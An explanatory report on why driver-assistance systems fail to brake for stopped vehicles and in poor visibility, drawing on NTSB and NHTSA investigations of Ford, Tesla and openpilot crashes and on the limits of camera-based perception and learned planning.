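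Tesla released software updates aimed at false braking in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA had identified no collisions, judged the demonstrated hazard low and closed the case without a recall, though it added that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints are a poor measure of frequency, since they also rose and fell with publicity. Even if false braking did become less frequent, Tesla may have improved its perception, or it may have raised a threshold and accepted more misses. The closing document contains no figures on misses that would distinguish between the two.

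False emergency braking is more dangerous because the car brakes much harder. Losing 15 mph in two seconds takes about a third of the braking force available on a dry road, while emergency braking can use all of it. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of false emergency braking in about 3 million Hondas to an engineering analysis. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 consumer complaints in that case, plus 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The agency expanded the analysis to include CR-V and Accord models from 2020 through 2022. A separate engineering analysis, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three crashes that injured eight people. For heavy Daimler trucks, NHTSA counted 347 reports, 24 crashes and one fatal incident.

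Investigators have not linked every one of these crashes to the braking. Still, the contrast with the Tesla case helps explain why carmakers require stronger evidence for an emergency stop than for gentle slowing.

### A stopped car and a bridge look alike to radar

Radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. The software subtracts the car's own speed to find how fast the object itself is moving. If the car is travelling at 72 mph, it approaches a stopped vehicle, a road sign and an overpass at 72 mph, so the software calculates a speed of zero for all three. It therefore can't use speed to distinguish the stopped vehicle from the sign or the overpass, as it could with a moving vehicle. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly, which makes it hard to tell whether an echo came from an object in the lane or above it.

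When driving above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that were already stopped when they came into sensor range. It still treats a car that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it as one to stop for.

Ford gave the NTSB two reasons: the software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and sudden braking without cause endangers surrounding traffic. Such mistakes are more likely at high speed because the car has to react to objects farther away, where the sensors are more prone to picking the wrong target. Ford said it believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry.

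The rule does not apply below 65 mph, although cruise control still has to classify the object as a hazard. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit, so a driver whose car has often slowed for stationary traffic on slower roads has little reason to expect it to behave differently on faster ones.

Above 65 mph, only AEB or the driver can respond to a vehicle that has never moved. The Mach-E assigns each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The manual warns that AEB can perform less well at night. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that, at high speed and at night, they would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake.

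### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

In San Antonio, a Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10. Approaching drivers had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph, and a driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid it. The Ford's airbag module recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on but sent no braking command. The module that stores camera and radar detections saved no data from the crash, so it is unclear whether the perception system missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence. In either case, cruise control would not have responded to the Honda if the sensors had never registered it as moving.

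The Philadelphia crash is better documented. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Just before the crash, a Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars. The NTSB recovered the last two seconds of data from the system that combines the Ford's camera and radar.

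| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined system | Recorded distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle, about 5 metres to the right | 71 metres | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None | | 0 |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle | 15 metres | 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle | 8 metres | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which was already in the next lane and slightly beyond the Elantra. The stationary vehicle matches the Elantra. The camera had registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone, which would explain the low confidence.

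The camera was not blocked. One second before impact, it saved a 160-by-120-pixel image that shows a car about 30 metres ahead and what appears to be a person standing beside it. An investigator could make out the car even at that low resolution, so the software misinterpreted the image. The Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so at 72 mph it could not have triggered braking for the person.

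Letting AEB brake at a lower confidence level would hardly have helped. The stationary Elantra first appeared in the record when the Ford was about 13 metres away, judging by the Ford's speed. If the Ford had started braking then and reached full braking 0.2 seconds later, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 67 mph. For the Ford to stop in time, the software needed to recognise the Elantra about 45 metres earlier.

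The drivers didn't brake or steer either. One had been glancing at the navigation screen, and the other was probably holding a phone. The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also impaired by alcohol, the contributing causes were her speed and a Ford design that permitted it.

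### When the car ahead swerves

Sometimes the car in front blocks the view of a stopped vehicle or other obstacle, then changes lanes at the last moment (a "cut-out"). This leaves the perception system with only a few images in which to recognise the obstacle, and no record of it moving.

In a hypothetical case, two cars are travelling at 70 mph, two seconds apart, and the first swerves one second before reaching a stopped truck. The second car is then three seconds, or 94 metres, from the truck. Full braking from 70 mph takes about 50 metres, so software that recognises the truck within a second can stop the car in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 47 metres before braking and hits the truck at about 17 mph. A distracted driver would hit it at a much higher speed.

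The San Antonio crash was not a cut-out, because the car that changed lanes was probably at least five seconds ahead of the Ford. The NTSB could not determine whether the Philadelphia crash was one. The Genesis certainly shortened the Ford's view of the Elantra, but the record starts too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes.

A clearer case happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, was following another vehicle in slow traffic on Interstate 405. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes, leaving a parked fire truck ahead of the Tesla. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the Tesla's cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow and accelerated from about 21 to 31 mph, towards a set speed of 80. The system detected a stationary object about half a second before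 impact and issued a collision warning, but AEB did not activate. Nobody was hurt. The crash shows that high speed is not necessary for this kind of failure. A car can stop from 31 mph in about 13 metres, but the Tesla did not detect the fire truck in time after the vehicle it was following moved away.

Track tests in China suggest that the difficulty is widespread. In July 2025 the car website Dongchedi put 36 models with driver assistance through six hazards on a closed highway, including a stopped vehicle revealed when the car ahead swerved, roadworks, and a crashed car at night. No model passed all six. Two Teslas did best, with five passes each, although they used only cameras and several competitors had lidar. Each model made only a handful of runs, too few for a reliable ranking. But so many designs failed that the problem is unlikely to come from one company's software, and the failures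 show that a good sensor does not guarantee a good response.

### Crossing trucks and a lane split

Autopilot had already been involved in several other kinds of crashes. According to Fortune (2021), NHTSA sent teams to 31 crashes involving partial automation between June 2016 and August 2021, and 25 of those involved Autopilot. The NTSB examined three fatal ones in which the obstacle was not a stopped car but something else that the car's braking functions did not handle well.

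In May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph in Williston, Florida, drove under a semitrailer that was turning across its path. The car had a camera and radar. The NTSB's 2017 report found that Tesla had not designed its driver-assistance system to identify a truck crossing the road, and that the system did not identify this one. The car did not slow down or issue a warning. Most systems at the time recognised vehicles from behind, and a trailer looks quite different from the side. Tesla said that the trailer's white side stood against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar ignores objects that look like overhead signs, to avoid false braking. If he was right, this filter contributed to the failure to detect the trailer.

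Almost the same crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway. Tesla had by then replaced its supplier's vision system with its own. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, Tesla said that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or a threat. The car again gave no warning and did not brake. The system in the Williston crash was not designed to recognise crossing traffic, whereas the Delray Beach software appears to have detected the truck at times and lost it again. Software that brakes only after a detection has persisted will not act on an intermittent one.

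In the March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, perception failed in two separate ways, first by misplacing the lane and then by missing the barrier in it. A Tesla Model X was approaching a point where an exit lane splits from the highway. Between the diverging lanes is a paved triangle with a painted line on each side, much like a lane. Autopilot steered the car into the triangle, which the NTSB's 2020 report attributes to limitations of the vision software. With no vehicle ahead, cruise control accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph, and it then hit a crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect such an object, and the system gave no warning and did not brake.

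### Five crashes with openpilot

The problem also affects aftermarket systems. Comma.ai sells a device that fits more than 325 car models and runs openpilot, open-source software that controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that two of the crashes killed three people in total, 11 others were injured, and the investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

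In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Flashing emergency lights made detectors' confidence fluctuate in tests by Feldman and colleagues, but no published evidence shows that they did so in this crash. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot, so the official software might have behaved differently.

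NHTSA's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles. This could mean that the software failed to detect the vehicles, or that it detected them but didn't brake. Lambert notes that the agency has confirmed the system was on in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. Comma.ai warns on its website that stopped vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control, so the company knew of the weakness, as Ford did.

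### Why test speeds mattered

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the standard tests of automatic emergency braking. All of them included a stopped vehicle, but they were run at lower speeds than the 72 and 75 mph at which the Fords crashed. According to the NTSB, NHTSA's rating programme tested braking against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. IIHS also tested at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European rating body, at up to about 50 mph.

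Higher speed makes perception harder, as well as braking. A car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 62 metres from 74 mph, assuming the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up and then slow the car at 1 g, about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. At the higher speed, the software must therefore recognise a stopped vehicle from about seven times as far away, where it appears about one-seventh as tall in the image. A system that recognises stopped cars only at the last moment can pass the low-speed test but be almost useless on a highway.

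Testers have since raised their speeds, with IIHS going to 43 mph in April 2025. Euro NCAP's 2024 protocol includes cut-outs, but only up to 56 mph and with a revealed vehicle that is still moving. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford in Philadelphia had kept to the 45 mph limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. At that speed, the 65 mph rule for cruise control also would not have applied.

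A federal standard will go further. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) creates a standard known as FMVSS 127, which requires AEB on new light vehicles. Congress had ordered such a rule in 2021, as NHTSA recounts in its November 2024 amendment. The compliance date for most vehicles is 1 September 2029. The NTSB sets out the main requirements:

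| Situation | Speed | What AEB must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, including a stationary one | Up to 62 mph | Avoid the collision |
| Vehicle ahead, including a stationary one | 62 to 90.1 mph | Activate, with no set reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian | Up to 45.4 mph | Avoid the collision |

The requirements also apply at night with low beams. At the speeds of the two Ford crashes, AEB would have to activate but would not have to prevent the impact. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) away to avoid a stationary vehicle. It also calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, braking equally hard from the same distance, would still hit the vehicle, but at about 39 mph.

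A simple braking calculation gives roughly the NTSB's figure. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. A distance just long enough to stop a car from 62 mph reduces it by 62², or 3,844. For a car starting at 74 mph, that leaves 74² − 3,844 = 1,632, whose square root is about 40, so the car would still be going about 40 mph.

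The risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision rises sharply with impact speed. Doecke and colleagues (2020), whom the NTSB cites, put it at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

This assumes that AEB starts reacting at the same distance at 74 mph as at 62. That is plausible, because a stopped car 45 metres away looks the same at either speed, although the software has less time to process the image at 74. But the standard does not require it. A carmaker worried about false alarms could require more certainty before braking above 62 mph, much as Ford's cruise control changes its behaviour at 65, and still comply by braking just before impact. This is why the NTSB calls the benefit at these speeds speculative.

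The standard also includes two tests for false braking. In one the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These tests can expose a crude design, but no track test can measure errors as rare as those in the example of the stopped cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once per 100,000 miles, a maker would have to drive it about 300,000 miles without any false braking. In practice, only cars on the road can supply that much data.

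Carmakers have contested the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA denied a petition to reconsider it and made only minor changes. In January 2025, the industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review it.

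## Can a camera system tell when it cannot see?

The Ford in Philadelphia had a usable image of the car it hit, but its software misread the image. Low sun, fog and dust can keep a car from appearing in the image at all. A human driver who runs into fog usually notices the poor view and slows down, but a perception network does neither unless engineers design it to. Carmakers can add degradation detection, which is software that checks whether the cameras can see well enough and warns the driver if they can't.

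### What glare, fog and dust do to an image

Software finds a dark car on a grey road partly by the difference in brightness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that during one exposure each pixel showing the road collects 200 photons and each pixel showing the car collects 100, so the car is 50% darker. When the sun is low and ahead, the windscreen and lens scatter some of its light across the image. If this adds 1,800 photons to every pixel, the road pixels collect 2,000 and the car pixels 1,900, so the car is only 5% darker. If the pixels can't record more than 1,500 photons, they all register 1,500, and the software can't distinguish the car from the road by brightness.

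Fog works differently, because its effect grows with distance. The droplets scatter light from the car away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. If a car has contrast C₀ up close, its contrast at distance d is

C = C₀ × 0.05^(d / V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 200 metres, a car keeps 47% of its contrast at 50 metres, 22% at 100 metres and 11% at 150 metres. The lane markings just ahead stay sharp, so much of the image may look normal. Airborne dust has a similar effect but is patchier, and a gust across a dry field can cut visibility from kilometres to a few dozen metres within seconds.

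Cars can deal with some poor conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may overcome darkness, and a change of exposure may compensate for a bright light. The agency uses the term "reduced visibility conditions" only for conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead.

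### Why the network may report a clear road

If fog lowers the score of a real car below the detection threshold, the planner receives the same list as on an empty road.

Better calibration would not solve this. When an image contains no information about a stretch of road, the best estimate of the chance of a stopped car there is how often cars are stopped there, which on a highway is almost never. A perfectly calibrated network could therefore give a score close to zero and be right nearly every time.

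The planner also needs an estimate of how far away the network would have detected a car if there had been one. If that distance is 60 metres, "no vehicle detected" applies only to the next 60 metres. A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 50 metres to stop under full braking, which leaves about a third of a second to detect an obstacle and start braking.

### A second classifier with its own errors

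Degradation detection can take the form of a second classifier that examines the camera images and scores how likely it is that the view is too poor. If the score passes a threshold, the car alerts the driver. The classifier can miss a degraded view or raise a false alarm, just as an object detector can, and engineers use two measures to describe the balance. With TP for correct alerts, FP for false alerts and FN for misses,

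precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of alerts that are justified, and recall is the share of degraded views that produce an alert. In a hypothetical example, a car drives for 10,000 minutes, and its view is degraded for 100 of them.

| Alert threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 80% | 40% |
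| 0.5 | 80 | 320 | 20 | 20% | 80% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier catches twice as many degraded views, but four out of five alerts are false, and drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. Overall accuracy is useless here because software that never issued an alert would be right 99% of the time.

Recall can also overstate how useful the alerts are, because an alert half a second before impact counts as correct in the table but gives the driver no time to act. At 70 mph a car reaches a dust cloud 100 metres ahead in about three seconds, so a classifier that reacts only once the car is inside the cloud loses those three seconds of warning.

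Someone also has to decide which training images to label as degraded. "Foggy" is a poor label, because light fog may do no harm, while the sun in one corner of an otherwise clear image may hide a car. The label should depend on whether the perception network misses things, and checking this requires other evidence of what was on the road, such as later images or another sensor.

A driver who gets a timely alert can lower a sun visor or move their head to escape glare, but in thick fog they may see no further than the camera does. Taking over in fog helps only if the driver slows down, which the car could also do by itself.

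### From one fatal crash to 3.2 million cars

Tesla developed its degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD entered an area of reduced visibility and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the crash under the Standing General Order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. NHTSA also refers to updates made in response to known crashes.

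On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after identifying four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Besides the death, one crash involved a reported injury. The agency wanted to examine how well FSD detects and responds to such conditions. By the end of this stage, it had narrowed the alleged defect to degradation detection, meaning a failure to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

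Little of the evidence is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that the agency had asked for data on 22 reported incidents that December, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns another eight in March, though some of these incidents may not have involved poor visibility. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on NHTSA's short summaries.

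On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. It now counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. According to NHTSA, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the check on it therefore failed together, as one would expect when both rely on the same images.

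Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes indicated that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. The result supports NHTSA's concern that the problem persists in the updated version. However, three out of nine is not the share of poor-visibility cases that the updated system detects, because a sample of crashes overrepresents situations in which the older software failed and leaves out every occasion on which an alert worked. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

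Nine is probably also an undercount. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, one of which concerns 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. The other 23 show what the agency needs to know before it can judge the system, but they are not findings.

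In one request, the agency asks how two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", were developed and tested. For each, it wants the number of true and false positives and negatives, which would yield precision and recall, along with the alert threshold and the reasons for any adjustment. It also asks how many training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust. If few do, the failsafe itself may be subject to distribution shift.

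NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it takes to alert the driver, and whether the car slows or steers before it hands over control. It requests the maximum distance at which the hardware detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how far ahead the system can tell whether the road is clear in each condition.

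In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise when they need to step in. A quieter alert could be a reasonable response to frequent false alarms, but it also makes real alarms easier to miss, especially for a driver who is not looking at the screen. The agency also asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking related to poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections.

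The request that has attracted the most attention is for communications, test records and data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. The contents are not public, so this is a guess from the title.

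### Tesla's reply

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. A week before that, it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. These include the requests on "Radar Saves Us", the details of the crashes, the thresholds for driver alerts and the reduction of false braking. The answers about the failsafe classifiers and the yellow alert were still due in August. Both dates have passed, but Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

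Tesla has since changed the software. In September, it began rolling out a feature that can steer, brake or accelerate to avoid an imminent collision even when a person is driving. The feature uses the same vision software as FSD, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), so it is unlikely to help when the cameras cannot see a car. FSD version 15, which reached its first customers in November, has a new network for interpreting images and better speed control in bad weather, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Slowing down in fog would address the danger more directly than an alert. Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical cases does not include a separate result for poor visibility.

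### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and later switched it off in older cars. Some of its engineers reportedly objected that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. In messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car would be safer without it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as also arguing that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the right route to a general solution. But people also crash in fog and glare, so this argument does not show that cameras are enough in those conditions.

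The argument about noise is stronger. In another invented example, the software estimates how far to one side a vehicle ahead is, to determine whether that vehicle is in the car's own lane. The camera's typical error is 0.2 metres in clear weather and 4 metres in fog, and the radar's is 1 metre in both. The errors are independent, so the best rule weights each sensor by one divided by the square of its error.

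| How the software combines the sensors | Error in clear weather | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.20 m | 4.0 m |
| Radar alone | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Equal weights | 0.51 m | 2.1 m |
| Best weights for clear weather, used throughout | 0.20 m | 3.8 m |
| Best weights for the actual conditions | 0.20 m | 0.97 m |

In clear weather, radar adds almost nothing here even when the software weights it well, and bad weighting more than doubles the error. This is Musk's point, and radar's false echoes from bridges make the problem more serious. In fog, radar cuts the error to a quarter, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable, so a car with radar also needs degradation detection.

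According to NHTSA, Tesla described "direct photon counting" in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term appears to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. Processing makes images look good to people but can discard small differences in very bright areas, such as the one between 2,000 and 1,900 photons in the glare example.

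Raw readings would preserve that difference but not remove the noise. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by about √N. Without glare, the difference of 100 photons is about seven times the variation of 14. With glare, the variation is 45, so the difference is only about twice that. Averaging over many pixels helps with a nearby car but less with a distant one, which covers few pixels. Photon counting could plausibly reduce the effect of glare, but "eliminates" overstates this. The claim also does not cover fog or dust, which remove contrast before the light reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

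### Would radar have helped?

The case for a second type of sensor is that it fails under different conditions. Glare does not affect radar, and fog and dust affect it little. Musk partly agreed, writing to Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied with examples of radars already available, and Electrek reports that Musk did not respond to that point. Lidar is another candidate, though Newsday (2026) reports that Musk has dismissed it as unnecessary. Lidar works in darkness but helps less than radar in fog, which also scatters its laser pulses.

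The two Ford crashes show that fitting radar is not enough, since both cars had it. One reason is how a car combines its sensors. If the camera misses half of stopped vehicles and radar independently misses 40%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects a vehicle misses 20% of them. A car that brakes only when both detect one misses 70%, more than with the camera alone, although it also brakes less often when nothing is there. Ford's emergency braking is closer to the stricter rule, since it needs high confidence from radar and camera together. In fog, such a rule can prevent the car from braking for a vehicle that radar has correctly detected, because the camera cannot see it.

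The Philadelphia crash partly fits Musk's complaint, since the software assigned no confidence to the late detection that probably came from radar. But removing the radar would not have helped, because it probably supplied the only detection. Degradation detection would not have helped either, because the camera's view was clear enough that there was no degradation to detect.

For the same reason, the Ford crashes tell us little about how radar would have performed in the nine FSD crashes, where the problem was poor visibility. Whether radar would have helped depends largely on whether the vehicles ahead were moving. Radar can readily detect a moving vehicle in fog, but a stationary one still looks much like a sign or a bridge to it. NHTSA's summaries do not give the speeds of the vehicles ahead.

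Tesla may have better evidence than anyone else, because some of its cars drove first with radar and then, after a software update, without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation work on reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions. Tesla obtained more time to answer this request and seven others.

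## What goes wrong when planning is learned too?

A car can detect everything around it and still do the wrong thing. Some Teslas running FSD appear to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. A missed detection is not the obvious explanation, since the cars had already stopped. In newer systems the planner is a neural network, or part of one, and can make its own errors.

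### From written rules to a single network

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) describes the usual division of driving software into perception, prediction and planning, where prediction estimates how other road users will move. In the simplest modular system, engineers write the planner's rules by hand. One rule might be that the path must end at the stop line if the signal for the car's lane is red. Engineers can test this rule on thousands of made-up situations without using any images. After a crash, they can check whether the mistake was in the list of objects from perception or in the rule.

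An end-to-end network turns camera images into a path, and engineers train all its layers together. Tesla describes FSD as one of these.

The main advantage of using a single learned network is that nobody has to decide in advance what perception should pass on to planning. A list of pedestrians' positions and speeds leaves out that one is looking at a phone and another is waving the car through. A single network can use such details if they help predict what a human driver would do. It also doesn't have to turn a detection score of 0.4 into a yes or no, so in principle it can slow down for a dark shape that might be a car. Imitating people can also make the driving smoother, because the car no longer switches abruptly between rules.

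When planning is learned too, engineers lose the list of detected objects and signals that the path was based on. They can train the network to report these as a by-product, but the path does not necessarily depend on those reports. Tesla's display has changed in a similar way. Before version 15 of FSD, the screen showed the cars, lanes and objects that the software had detected. The new version shows a realistic video of the surroundings, generated by the driving network, with arrows for the turns it plans, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). This gives drivers a better view of the plan, but the video can look convincing even where the network's predictions are uncertain.

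### Small errors that add up

The basic way to train such a network is imitation learning. For each moment in a recording of human driving, the network receives the images and outputs a path, and training reduces the gap between that path and the one the human took. Developers can add other methods, such as practice in simulation. Tesla discloses little about the mix of methods it uses, so it is hard to say how much the known faults of imitation learning affect FSD.

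One fault is that errors compound, because the network's own mistakes cause a distribution shift. If the car drifts half a metre towards the edge of the lane, the network has few examples of how to recover, since the good drivers in its training recordings rarely drift that far. Another error becomes more likely, and it takes the car into a situation even less like the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010, which *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) restates. In the form of an upper bound, it is

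J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the expert, π̂ is the network that imitates the expert, and J is the expected total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance of a wrong action per step in situations from the expert's own driving.

Suppose the error rate ε is 0.0001 and the drive lasts T = 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second. If every error stayed isolated, the expected extra cost would be Tε, or 0.01. The bound is T²ε, or 1, a hundred times as much.

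The square comes from the worst case, in which one error leaves the car in a situation where every later action is wrong too. An error at the first step then makes all 100 steps wrong, an error at the second makes 99 wrong, and so on. These numbers add up to 5,050, and multiplying by 0.0001 gives about 0.5, the same order of magnitude as the bound. Real cars usually do much better, because a network that has learned to steer back towards the middle of the lane corrects most of its drift.

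*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the classic remedy, DAgger. The network drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the network trains again with these examples added to its data. One of the tests was steering in a 3D racing game, where crashes harm no one. On public roads, a driver who takes over from the car can provide a similar correction, but only for errors the driver notices.

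### Copying the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identifies a second fault, which is that a network can learn to rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. Suppose the recordings show a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the lamp. When the network drives, the lamp stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake because the lamp is off. More recordings would not help, since the lamp accompanies braking in all of them.

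The lamp is easy to hide from the network, but the car's own recent motion can mislead it in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes networks that see a short history and learn to repeat the previous action. At ten steps a second, such a network gets 299 of 300 steps right during a 30-second wait at a red light, but it misses the step at which the driver sets off.

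Traffic lights offer many misleading cues of this kind. Cars in the next lane usually start moving when the light turns green, so a network could learn to go when they go. It would be right at most intersections but run the red light where the next lane has its own green arrow. This would fit the reports of Teslas that stopped and then started moving while the light was still red, though no public evidence shows that it is the cause.

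The published remedies have been tested in much simpler settings than a city street. De Haan and colleagues validated theirs only in simplified, synthetic tasks. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting situation to help reveal which cues don't influence the expert. They tested this on two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart.

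### Why a good score on recorded drives can mislead

Causal confusion is hard to catch because, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, a confused network can have a low error on recorded data and still perform poorly once it is in control. In a test on recordings, called an open-loop test, the network proposes a path and the software compares it with the path the human drove. The next image comes from the recording regardless of what the network proposed. The usual measure is the L2 error, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds.

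The network's mistakes therefore never change its next input, so they can't compound. The measure also counts any departure from the human's path as an error. A path half a metre to the left, into empty road, has the same L2 error as one half a metre to the right, into a parked car.

A planner can score well on a benchmark without seeing the road. Zhai and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past path, its speed and similar data, but no camera images or lidar. On nuScenes, it performed about as well as planners that used those sensors, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that end-to-end planners given the car's own speed also tended to rely on it and underuse camera images. They blamed both the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes and the measures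 used to score planners, and proposed a new measure of whether the planned path stays on the road.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a blind planner assumes that it will continue at that speed. If the human driver speeds up gently, at 0.1 metres per second squared, the planner is off by 45 cm after three seconds. If a child steps out and the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 8 metres, while the planner predicts that it will travel 30 metres. That error of 22 metres could kill the child, but if it happens in one recording out of 1,000, it adds only about 2 cm to the average error.

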